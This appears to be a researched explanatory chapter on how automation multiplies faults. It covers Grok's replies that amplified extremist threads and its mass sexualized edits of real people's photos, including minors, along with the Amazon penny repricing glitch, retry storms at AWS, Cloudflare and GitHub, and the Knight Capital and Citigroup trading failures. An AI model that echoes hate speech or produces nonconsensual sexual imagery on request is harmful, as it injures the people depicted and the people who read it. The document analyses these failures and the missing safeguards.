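Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update accidentally restored some old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and that they stayed live for 16 hours. Through tests that included removing parts of the instructions, xAI traced the behavior to three lines. These instructed Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together they made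 Grok prioritize agreeing with earlier posts in a thread over following its other rules.

When a user mentioned Grok below an extremist post, the program read the thread, and the faulty instructions led it to reply with similar extremism. Its reply then became part of the thread, so Grok would read it the next time someone mentioned Grok there. xAI confirmed that the fault reinforced hate speech already present in a thread, but did not say how often Grok echoed its own posts.

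xAI had access to the code and the test results, but it also had an interest in describing the episode as an accident. Over the 4 July weekend it had intentionally told Grok not to "shy away" from politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out. The older instructions pushed in the same direction, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

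Grok's error itself mattered more than the one in the NHS case, because the posts would have been hateful even with one reader. But the public threads gave Grok extremist material to imitate and an audience. In a private chat, the same instructions would have led Grok to echo one user's views. This could be bad for someone already drawn to extremism, but nobody else would have seen it. xAI froze the public account that evening and left private chats running, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. It's unclear whether private chats had the fault, since xAI described it as a problem with the @grok account.

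### Grok's image edits

In December 2025 growing numbers of X users asked Grok to sexualize photographs of real people, mostly women but also children. Unlike the contractor in Croydon, these users knew what they were doing. The failure was that Grok's automated account carried out their requests and posted the images publicly without an adequate check. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, found that users didn't need any tricks to get round Grok's safeguards.

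In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. Their data came from a company that collects posts on X. They used one AI model to find women and another to detect sexual content in 525,000 of the images, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

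The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that Grok generated about three million sexualized images. With the help of an AI tool, it classified 12,995 of 20,000 randomly sampled images as sexualized, then applied that share to an estimated 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The total is higher partly because it includes men and children, and the definition was broad enough to cover swimwear. The total may also include pictures of people who don't exist, because the center didn't look at the users' requests, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

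The sample contained 101 sexualized images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. Because that count is small, sampling error alone gives a plausible range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for classification mistakes. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. That is too strong, because 23,000 is the middle of the range and the center's categories were not legal ones.

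X's design made the harm worse. AI Forensics found that 95% of the mentions of Grok in its sample were replies to other people's posts, so the altered image could appear under the original photograph, where the person in it and her followers were likely to see it. The request was also public, which showed onlookers what to ask for. Users may have copied the requests they saw, prompting still more requests, and this feedback loop would help explain the fourteenfold rise. But nobody has measured how strong the effect was, and the surge also followed posts by Musk sharing Grok's images, including one of himself in a bikini.

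X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January. Verified users had produced 22% of the images before then, so the restriction shut out most users but left the capability in place. About five days later, X said it would stop the account from making images of real people in revealing clothing. The share of Grok's images that showed people in minimal clothing fell from about half in late December to below 10% by mid-January. Engadget reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that some images from deleted posts still opened at their direct web addresses, and that 29% of the sexualized images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

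On 12 January, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X. On 26 January, the European Commission opened its own investigation of Grok on X and extended an existing one into X's recommendation systems (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Neither regulator had reached a decision on Grok by the autumn. In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content, for which it can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). In December, Vergnolle still saw the European case as a test to come, and found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok.

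Grok was also available as a private chatbot with much the same fault. Conger and colleagues reported that its separate app and website continued to produce sexual images after X restricted the public account. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, and that images from the separate service were far more explicit than those on X. Making the tool private therefore didn't prevent the abuse, and users could still post the images elsewhere, but Grok no longer automatically published each one beneath the victim's own photograph.

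British law made a similar distinction. In February, Ofcom (2026) said it could investigate the spread of these images on X, but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Online Safety Act mainly covers material that users share with each other or find through a search. Since 6 February, a separate rule has made it unlawful to create such an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one, even if nobody else sees it.

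## How do APIs and automatic retries multiply a fault?

A program can use an API to repeat a mistaken action thousands of times before anyone looks at the result. This can multiply a mistake even when no one receives a message, whereas mentions and mailing lists multiply a mistake by the number of people who receive it.

A shopkeeper who types a new price into a website sees it on the screen and will probably notice if a £50 game now costs a penny. A program can make the same change through an API without anyone typing or seeing the price. Changing 2,000 prices by hand would take about 11 hours at 20 seconds each, while a program might need a minute. The API normally checks that a price is a valid number, but often not that it makes sense, so it may accept £0.01 for a £50 game.

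### The penny sale on Amazon

RepricerExpress, a company in Derry, sold a tool that adjusted merchants' prices on Amazon to keep them competitive. Its website had described the service as "risk free and safe in every way". Between 7 and 8 p.m. on 12 December 2014, the tool cut prices on Amazon's UK site to as little as 1p, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). *Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas as glitch cuts prices* (Neate, 2014) reports that thousands of items were affected and that scores of small family businesses suffered heavy losses.

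Fortune (2014) attributed the fall to a self-reinforcing loop of price cuts. Such a loop would be the reverse of the one that raised the price of *The Making of a Fly*. If each round cuts the price by 10%, a £50 item reaches a penny after 81 rounds. That would take almost three months at the booksellers' pace of one round a day, but only about 40 minutes at one round every 30 seconds. However, a single faulty instruction to use the lowest possible price would have had the same result, so it is less certain that a loop caused the fall than that prices fell.

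Shoppers soon found the low prices. Amazon's systems accepted their orders and began shipping some of them, so an error in the repricing software could lead to a delivery without a merchant approving any step. The video games retailer Go2Games told Channel 4 News that it had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78. Bold (2014) reported that RepricerExpress needed a few more hours to restore the prices and said Amazon had cancelled the vast majority of orders.

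Estimates of the damage vary widely. Fortune reported losses of up to $30,000 per business, while a merchant quoted in EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* said £100,000 worth of stock had gone within two hours. Both could be right, because stock sold for a penny is not lost if Amazon cancels the order in time. The largest figure, up to 75 million items, came from FeedVisor, a competitor of RepricerExpress, and appeared in Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p* (2014). That would be up to 37,500 items for each of the roughly 2,000 sellers in the same article, which seems high for small family businesses.

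Total Retail describes a similar fault at another repricing company, Appeagle, that put some sellers' products on sale for a penny for about 15 minutes. Appeagle traced it to one line of code in an update it was making to meet Amazon's new requirements for repricing software. At both RepricerExpress and Appeagle, a rule that rejected any price below what the seller had paid would have stopped the error, whether the rule was in the repricing software or in Amazon's API.

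### How one request becomes 64

Programs also multiply requests when something fails, because developers usually write them to try again. Retries work well against brief, random faults. If 1% of requests fail at random and a program tries each request up to twice, only one request in 10,000 fails both times.

But a request often passes through several layers of software, and each may retry it separately. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's book on running large services, gives the example of an overloaded database with three layers above it. Each layer makes up to four attempts before it reports a failure.

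1. A backend server tries the database four times, then reports a failure to the frontend server.
2. The frontend server tries the backend four times, so the database receives 16 requests.
3. The code in the user's browser tries the frontend four times, so the database receives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests.

The user has clicked once, and no layer has made more than four attempts.

The average is lower than 64 when the database can still answer some requests, because the retries stop at the first success. If each attempt fails at random with probability *p*, the average number of attempts is

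1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*⁶³ = (1 − *p*⁶⁴)/(1 − *p*).

This is the sum for a feedback loop with a gain of *p*, cut off after 64 terms.

| Attempts that fail | Average requests to the database, one layer of retries | Average requests to the database, three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.88 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 3.44 | 9.99 |
| 99% | 3.94 | 47 |
| 100% | 4 | 64 |

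On an ordinary day the extra retry layers add almost nothing to the load. They matter only when the database is already close to total failure and least able to handle more requests. During an overload, each extra attempt makes the next one more likely to fail, so the failures aren't independent.

Engineers can easily miss this danger. Brooker (2021) writes in *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, from experience at Amazon Web Services, that adding retries looks like an improvement because it lowers the daily error rate. But the same change can turn a small outage into a retry storm, an overload caused by many programs repeating failed requests.

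Google's chapter also gives a second-by-second example of such a storm. A server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which clients retry a second later alongside 10,100 new requests, so it then rejects 200. A second later it rejects 300. If this continued for a minute, the excess would grow from 1% of capacity to 61%. The example leaves out a good deal, including the capacity a real server uses to reject requests, which makes the overload worse.

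### Clients that return together

An outage also synchronizes a service's clients, the programs that use it. Suppose 60,000 clients each contact a service once a minute, at scattered moments, so that it receives about 1,000 requests a second. When the service goes down, every client loses its connection at once. If each one waits exactly 30 seconds before retrying, all 60,000 requests arrive in the same second, 60 times the normal rate.

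If 60,000 programs retry at once and the service can handle 2,000 requests a second, the other 58,000 fail, wait another 30 seconds and try again together. Even if rejecting requests uses none of its capacity, the service needs 30 waves, or almost 15 minutes, to serve everyone. If the programs had spread their attempts randomly over a minute, the service would have received its usual 1,000 requests a second. Google therefore recommends random delays between retries, and warns that even a brief network fault can set off these waves.

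A company can create the same problem inside its own systems. On 4 March 2026, a scheduler at OpenAI ran a large batch of queued infrastructure actions at once. This reduced capacity for several AI models, and API users had slow or failed requests for about 30 minutes (OpenAI, 2026).

### Overloads that outlast their cause

Sometimes an overload continues after engineers have fixed whatever started it. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern a metastable failure. In its definition, which Brooker quotes, a trigger pushes a system into "a bad state that persists even when the trigger is removed". The paper regards the feedback loop that sustains this state as the root cause, because many different triggers can start the same loop.

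*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a retry storm. A server can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Another program on the same machine then reduces the server's capacity to 600. Requests begin to time out, clients send them again, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the other program finishes, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so requests keep timing out and clients keep resending them. Brooker points out that the server may be working at full capacity on requests whose senders have stopped waiting.

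Huang and colleagues also worked out when a system is safe from this. If retries and similar effects can multiply the load by at most *w*, a system always recovers once the trigger is gone, provided that its

normal load < normal capacity / *w*.

In the example *w* is 2, so the safe limit is 500 requests a second and a load of 700 is too high. With three layers of retries *w* could be 64, which lowers the limit to about 16 requests a second, or less than 2% of the server's capacity. Hardly any company would pay for so much idle equipment. Many systems therefore run above the safe limit all the time, usually without incident.

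The researchers searched hundreds of companies' public incident reports to find out how common these failures were. They found 21 metastable failures and added one from Twitter, where some of them worked, making 22 at 11 organizations. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. Engineers' errors, such as a bad configuration or an undetected bug, accounted for about 45% of the triggers, and nearly half of the incidents had more than one trigger. The failures most often lasted four to ten hours, though one at IBM lasted over three days. In more than half, engineers had to shed load by deliberately refusing or slowing some requests.

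These numbers don't measure how often metastable failures happen, because companies mostly publish reports on serious incidents, and many reports lack the detail needed to identify such failures. The researchers marked some cases as only plausible. They also found that at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable, which is a better guide to how much the problem matters but covers only one company.

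Other processes besides retries can sustain an overload. In the Twitter case, a test with heavy traffic on a busy day made requests queue up. The queue filled the computers' memory, so the computers spent more time clearing out unused data, which slowed them down and lengthened the queue. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that some metastable failures don't involve overload. If that's right, engineers who watch only the load would miss them.

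### Cloudflare's dashboard, September 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that protects and speeds up websites, and its customers change their settings on a web dashboard. At 16:32 UTC on 12 September 2025, the company released a new version of the dashboard with a small mistake, which it explained in a post-mortem the next day (Cloudflare, 2025).

The dashboard uses React, a library for building web pages. React redraws parts of a page when its data change, and can then run extra code, such as a call to an API. To avoid needless calls, developers list the values that the code depends on, and React reruns the code only if one of them has changed. Cloudflare's developers had listed an object that the page rebuilt at every change. React treated each rebuilt object as new, even if its contents were the same, so browsers called the API many times instead of once. If the API's response changed the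 page's data, each call would have led to another, which would fit Cloudflare's description of the bug as a loop.

The calls went to the Tenant Service, which helps check whether a user is allowed to make a request. Many of Cloudflare's other APIs can't process requests without that check. The service handled the extra calls for 78 minutes. At 17:50, Cloudflare began installing a new version of it. Seven minutes later the service was overloaded, and the dashboard and many APIs began to fail.

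Engineers gave the service more computing power, and by 18:17 the APIs were 98% available, but the dashboard had not recovered. The team thought remaining errors in the Tenant Service might be responsible and released a patch at 18:58, which took the APIs down again. They introduced a temporary rate limit at 19:01. At 19:12 they reversed the patch, and the dashboard came back. Cloudflare's network kept running throughout the 75 minutes, so the outage affected only customers who were using the dashboard or changing their settings.

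When the Tenant Service restarted, every open dashboard tried to log in again. These requests destabilized the service, which caused the dashboards to retry their logins. Engineers call such a rush a thundering herd, and the React bug made this one larger. Cloudflare now plans to add random delays to the dashboard.

The fault was also hard to find because the logs showed heavy traffic but didn't let engineers easily tell retries from new requests. Many retries would have suggested that the Tenant Service was failing and clients were reacting to it, whereas many new requests would have pointed to the dashboard. Cloudflare decided to have the dashboard label each request as a retry or a new request.

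The outage resembles a metastable failure but isn't a clear example, because Cloudflare fixed the React bug only after service had returned. Part of the trigger was therefore present throughout, and the login rush was not the only thing keeping the load high.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, on 19 and 20 October 2025 shows the difference more clearly. It began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB's servers through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. One AWS program regularly drew up plans of which addresses to list, and three copies of a second program applied them independently. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) attributes the fault to unlucky timing.

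1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the plan already in place. Then it ran into unusual delays and had to retry several updates.
2. Meanwhile, another copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The delayed copy reached DynamoDB's entry for the Northern Virginia region and replaced the newer plan with its own, which was now badly out of date. It did not repeat the check.
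4. The other copy's clean-up deleted the outdated plan, and every address in the entry disappeared with it.

The deletion also left the system unable to apply further plans, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, 2 hours and 37 minutes after the outage began. Customers could use DynamoDB again within another 15 minutes.

But EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual servers, did not recover. One of its programs keeps a lease, a temporary claim, on each physical machine and renews it every few minutes. Renewing a lease requires DynamoDB, so the leases had been expiring since shortly before midnight. EC2 could not start new virtual servers on a machine without a lease, but those already running were unaffected.

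When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many leases that the attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. If a renewal has to finish within five minutes, for example, and the queue is six minutes long, all the work is wasted and the queue never gets shorter. AWS called this a "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting new work and restarting selected machines to clear their queues, and by 5:28 a.m. the program had renewed every lease.

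| Pacific time | What was wrong | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. to 2:25 a.m. | DynamoDB had no addresses | Original fault |
| 2:25 to 5:28 a.m. | Lease renewals timed out and queued again | Self-sustaining overload |
| 5:28 to 10:36 a.m. | New servers waited for their network settings | Backlog |
| 5:30 to 9:36 a.m. | Automatic health checks removed working equipment from service | Side effect of the backlog |
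| 11:23 a.m. to 1:50 p.m. | Engineers gradually lifted their limits on requests | Cautious recovery |

The period from 2:25 to 5:28 a.m. is a clear example of a metastable failure, because the overload continued after its trigger had gone and engineers ended it by reducing the load. *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, by Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, defines the term as "a self-sustaining congestive collapse". The backlog of network settings was different, because it shrank as AWS worked through it.

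The health checks worked roughly as designed but made the problem worse. They failed on new servers that had not yet received their network settings, so they took equipment out of service, then put it back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays caused more equipment to drop out until engineers turned off automatic removal at 9:36 a.m.

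The event lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes, and more than 80% of that time came after AWS had repaired the addresses. The later problems were narrower, so they may not have caused the same share of the harm. These problems also depended on how long the original fault had lasted. If engineers had restored DynamoDB within half an hour, fewer leases would have expired, and the program might have been able to renew them all.

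### Retries and AI services in 2026

AI companies have since had similar outages. On 20 April 2026 a temporary disruption overloaded a system that checks whether ChatGPT users are logged in. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its "retry, caching, and routing behavior" amplified the overload and hindered recovery. Some users had to log in again, which probably put more load on the login systems. The company later said it would stop such failures from triggering unnecessary logins. The disruption lasted about an hour and 40 minutes.

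A GitHub outage on 17 August 2026 began when record traffic overloaded the machines that distribute requests in one data center. It lasted 7 hours and 35 minutes, and GitHub (2026) blamed part of the delay on a retry bug in VS Code, a popular program for writing software. When the service that issues access credentials for Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, responded slowly, copies of VS Code sent it many extra requests. The service's traffic rose from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000, according to GitHub's status report, quoted in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026).

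Hochstein points out that GitHub could not have ended the incident by correcting VS Code, since the faulty code was already on users' computers. Engineers had to block the credential requests at the edge of GitHub's network and then gradually accept them again. In *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*, GitHub promised consistent limits on retries between its services.

In these two outages, ordinary software repeated the requests, even though the services were for AI. AI agents were more directly involved on 9 February 2026, when an unexpected surge of traffic to Copilot's coding agent exceeded one of GitHub's internal rate limits. For about six hours, 154,000 users had failed requests, according to GitHub's *Degraded performance for Copilot Coding Agent* (2026). The requests failed because of the limit, and engineers solved the problem by raising it. Users received "500" errors, the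 general code for a server fault. Google's chapter recommends a specific code for overload, because a client that can't distinguish a refusal from a passing fault is likely to try again.

An AI agent can add another layer of retries. The software kit that connects it to an API may already make four attempts, and when these fail, the agent's model may call the same tool again. If it calls the tool four times in total, the 64 requests in Google's example become 256. According to the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026), an agent that has reached its usage limit can spend the rest of a session on retries that count against the same limit, without completing any work. The blog recommends at most two or three retries per operation across all layers combined, and none by the agent itself if the software kit already retries.

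## How did one faulty trading program lose $460 million in 45 minutes?

On 1 August 2012, a trading program at the brokerage firm Knight Capital kept buying and selling shares for customers whose orders it had already filled. A program that retries failed requests normally stops once a request succeeds, but this one kept trading until staff stopped it. By then, Knight had made billions of dollars' worth of trades that no customer wanted, and it lost more than $460 million getting out of them.

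The most detailed account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings. The SEC wanted to show that Knight had broken a rule about safeguards, so the order covers the missing safeguards thoroughly but gives few times for events during the 45 minutes.

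### How Knight's old code came back

Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares. One exchange may not have that many on offer at a good price, so the broker's software splits the request, known as the parent order, into smaller child orders. It might send one for 300 shares to one exchange and one for 200 to another. As the exchanges report completed trades, the software adds up the shares and stops sending orders when the total reaches 1,000. Knight's program for this, SMARS, ran on eight servers. It failed because of a series of decisions that began nine years earlier.

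1. SMARS once had a feature called Power Peg, which sent out child orders and counted the shares traded until it had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the share counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code. Power Peg could no longer detect that an order was full, but nobody retested it.
3. In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new program for small investors' orders. Knight wrote code to handle these orders and reused Power Peg's old flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. "Yes" had once switched on Power Peg and would now switch on the new code, which was meant to replace it.
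4. Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.
5. On 1 August, orders arrived with the flag set to "yes". Seven servers ran the new code correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg.

If Knight had avoided any one of three mistakes (breaking the counter, reusing the flag or missing the server), the other two would probably have done little harm.

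Power Peg had become a *runaway agent*, one that keeps acting after its task is done because nothing stops it. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders had been filled but didn't pass this on to SMARS, so Power Peg never got the information it needed. Tay and ARMM ran away for a different reason: their output came back to them as input.

### From 212 orders to 4 million trades

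While handling 212 customer orders, the faulty code made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, involving over 397 million shares. It made roughly 19,000 trades per customer order, or 1,500 a second. The average trade was about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of individual orders would not have caught the fault.

Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy. Together these positions came to $6.65 billion, and Knight lost about 7% of that.

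The SEC didn't explain how the loss arose, but Knight's own effect on prices probably accounts for much of it. A firm whose buying pushes a stock steadily from $10 to $11 pays about $10.50 a share on average. If the price then falls back to $10, the firm loses almost 5% when it sells.

Knight's trades could affect investors who had no dealings with the firm, because everyone trading a stock on an exchange shares its price. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of the trading volume and contributed to a price move of over 5%. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half the volume and the price moved by over 10%. Someone who put $1,000 into a stock that had just risen 10% got shares that would have cost $909 before the rise, while people selling the same stock gained.

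### The brakes that were missing or unconnected

Knight checked orders at several points before they reached SMARS, but it had hardly any checks on the orders SMARS sent out. The SEC singled out the lack of a control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a control would not have required anyone to know about Power Peg, because once a broker has bought the 1,000 shares a customer ordered, any further purchase for that order is a mistake.

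One control limited prices by stopping SMARS from buying at more than 9.5% above the best price on offer when the order arrived, or selling at more than 9.5% below the best bid. But it didn't apply to orders that Knight received before the market opened and meant to send to the opening auction, and all 212 orders were of this type.

The unwanted trades piled up in an internal account with a limit of $2 million. Knight had not connected that limit to any control that could block orders, so trading continued after the account passed it. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic cutoff at $2 million would have acted within the first second.

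Knight relied on a monitoring program called PMON, which showed positions after the trades had taken place. PMON sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the people watching had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy and then gave inaccurate figures. Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened, but the account that held them also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly find out where the growing positions were coming from.

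Knight had also received a warning before trading began. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg, a feature Knight had abandoned nine years earlier, turned out to be the cause of the losses. Staff had almost an hour and a half to investigate before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff didn't normally read them when they arrived.

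Knight knew how to make trading programs stop automatically, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they exceeded limits on profits and losses. The firm had also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover data from a weekend test to quote prices on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then added safeguards to that one system but did not consider more broadly how to keep its other systems from sending mistaken orders.

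Its compliance reviews had a similar gap. Staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, which can't reveal a missing control.

### What staff did during the 45 minutes

Knight had no procedure for a serious fault and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a system from the market. Its technology team tried to find the problem while SMARS was still trading. The emails about Power Peg were available, but nobody used them to diagnose the fault.

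The team then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is a common and often good first response to a software fault. But these servers still contained Power Peg, and orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes". All eight servers could now run the faulty code, and more parent orders triggered it. The SEC found that this "worsened the problem". It didn't report when the team removed the code or how many of the 212 orders went through the seven servers, so its findings don't show how much of the loss the removal caused.

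Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the trading even if nobody understood the fault. Staff might have hesitated because this would also have interrupted legitimate business, since SMARS handled at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares. But the fault cost an average of $10 million a minute. If the loss had grown steadily, disconnecting after five minutes would have kept it to about $50 million.

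### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

A human trader's typing error started a similar incident at Citigroup's London trading firm on 2 May 2022. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The order system accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index, and each unit was worth about $7,684. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units, which created a $444 billion basket of orders in 349 stocks, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

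The trader checked the total, but the field that should have shown it relied on an outside price feed. The feed wasn't working, so the software used a price of −1. Multiplied by 58 million, this gave −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader looked only at this one.

Citigroup used two types of limit. A *hard block* rejects an order, and the trader can't override it. A *soft block* shows a warning, which the trader can dismiss. The orders that got past both went to a program that would sell the shares gradually over the day.

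| What happened to the orders | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks rejected some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Selling program refused others, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Selling program accepted the rest | 284 | $189 billion |
| Selling program suspended some after starting to sell | 242 | $163 billion |
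| No control suspended the remainder | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The first two reductions kept $255 billion from reaching the selling program. In just under 14 minutes, the program sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader had intended. Citigroup lost $48 million. A main index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes, though the regulators said only that the sales "coincided" with the drop.

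Unlike Knight's program, the slow selling program spread its sales over the day. It did this to get a good price, but the delay also limited the damage by giving the trader time to notice the mistake.

### Why the warnings failed

The system put 711 messages in one pop-up window, with only the first 18 visible. Reading them all at five seconds each would have taken about an hour. The trader dismissed every soft warning with one click, without scrolling down.

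The warning for baskets worth more than $100 million should have been the most useful, but it was at the bottom of the list, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisor of large financial firms. It also didn't give the basket's value because the price data were missing, so the broken feed had disabled two checks.

A clearer window might not have been enough. After dismissing the warnings, the trader saw a final confirmation box that showed the correct total, about $196 billion, and clicked "OK". A soft block leaves the decision to the person who made the mistake and still thinks the order is right. That person may also be used to dismissing warnings. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up that turned out to matter, and explained that traders saw it often. Internal auditors had reported three months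 earlier that managers weren't monitoring how traders overrode soft blocks.

The hard blocks worked because they stopped orders regardless of what the trader believed. They still let through $196 billion, because Citigroup had set them at $2 billion, or 200 million shares, for each stock and had no hard block on the whole basket. The 291 orders that got through averaged about $670 million each, more than 11 times the sale the trader had intended.

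Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on whole baskets since 2013. Its limit in 2022 was $4 billion, low enough to reject the entire London order. Citigroup added the block in London 11 days after the incident. A hard block can also stop a large trade that a client wants, which may be why firms set generous limits. But $4 billion was almost 70 times the intended trade and still less than 1% of the mistaken one.

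The selling program had its own control that suspended sales of a stock if its price moved too far. Citigroup had loosened the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it. At 15%, the control stopped only eight orders. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold four days after the incident.

Like the pop-up, the people monitoring the system failed to stop the orders. The PRA found that the usual monitoring team was on leave and that its replacement didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As the market fell, the replacement team called other desks and checked the news to find out why. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had found the error on a risk screen and cancelled the orders.

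### A brake that Citigroup switched off by accident

Citigroup had already had a fault much more like Knight's. In May 2021 its software began sending about 600 child orders a second for a single stock. An exchange noticed, and Citigroup's staff cancelled the parent order, but by then the software had generated 1,066,493 child orders, which would take about half an hour at that rate.

Four months earlier, Citigroup had turned off some checks because another system already performed them. A bug meant that this also turned off the control against duplicate orders. The monitoring team received no alerts because the alerts came from that control. A lack of alerts can mean either that nothing is wrong or that the control is off, so firms need to test their controls regularly by sending orders that should be rejected.

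### What the rules require

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, and firms had to start complying in July 2011. *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires a broker's controls to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. They must also reject orders that exceed set price or size limits, individually or over a short period, or that appear to be duplicates. The broker must control these financial checks itself and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

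The controls have to reject bad orders, so a warning that a trader can dismiss would not be enough. The rule doesn't specifically require a *kill switch*, a control that stops an agent immediately and can cancel its pending actions. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what the accident had cost the firm.

The EU's counterpart, a regulation known as RTS 6, has applied since January 2018 and is more specific than the American rule. Firms must limit the price, value and volume of each order, as well as the number of messages they send to an exchange. They must also limit how many times a trading program can repeat a strategy before it switches off and stays off until a designated member of staff restarts it. Alerts must appear within five seconds. A firm may let a blocked order through only in exceptional circumstances,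 after risk staff have checked it and a designated person has approved it.

RTS 6 also requires a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders. This would have helped Citigroup, which had $24.6 billion of orders waiting when the trader noticed the error and needed several attempts to cancel them. It would have helped Knight less, because cancelling waiting orders doesn't undo completed trades or stop a program from sending new orders. The limit on repetition fits Knight's fault better. A cap of 1,000 trades per parent order, for example, would have limited Knight to 212,000 trades, about 5% of the actual number.

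Two British regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, more than it had lost on the trades, under rules that require firms to have effective controls against mistaken orders. The PRA's case was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

The main requirements of the American rule, Rule 15c3-5, are not due to change. In June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing a different rule, which stops exchanges from carrying out trades at worse prices than those displayed elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026) lists only "conforming amendments" to Rule 15c3-5, which refers to the rule the SEC would abolish. Gayed's *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (2026) reports that the proposal was still pending in October and that a senior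 SEC official expected the change in the first quarter of 2027.

The American rule lets firms choose their own capital and credit limits, and a limit set too high offers little protection. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that 13 years after Knight's failure, FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, still found firms with unreasonable limits.

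## How do many trading programs turn one shock into a crash?

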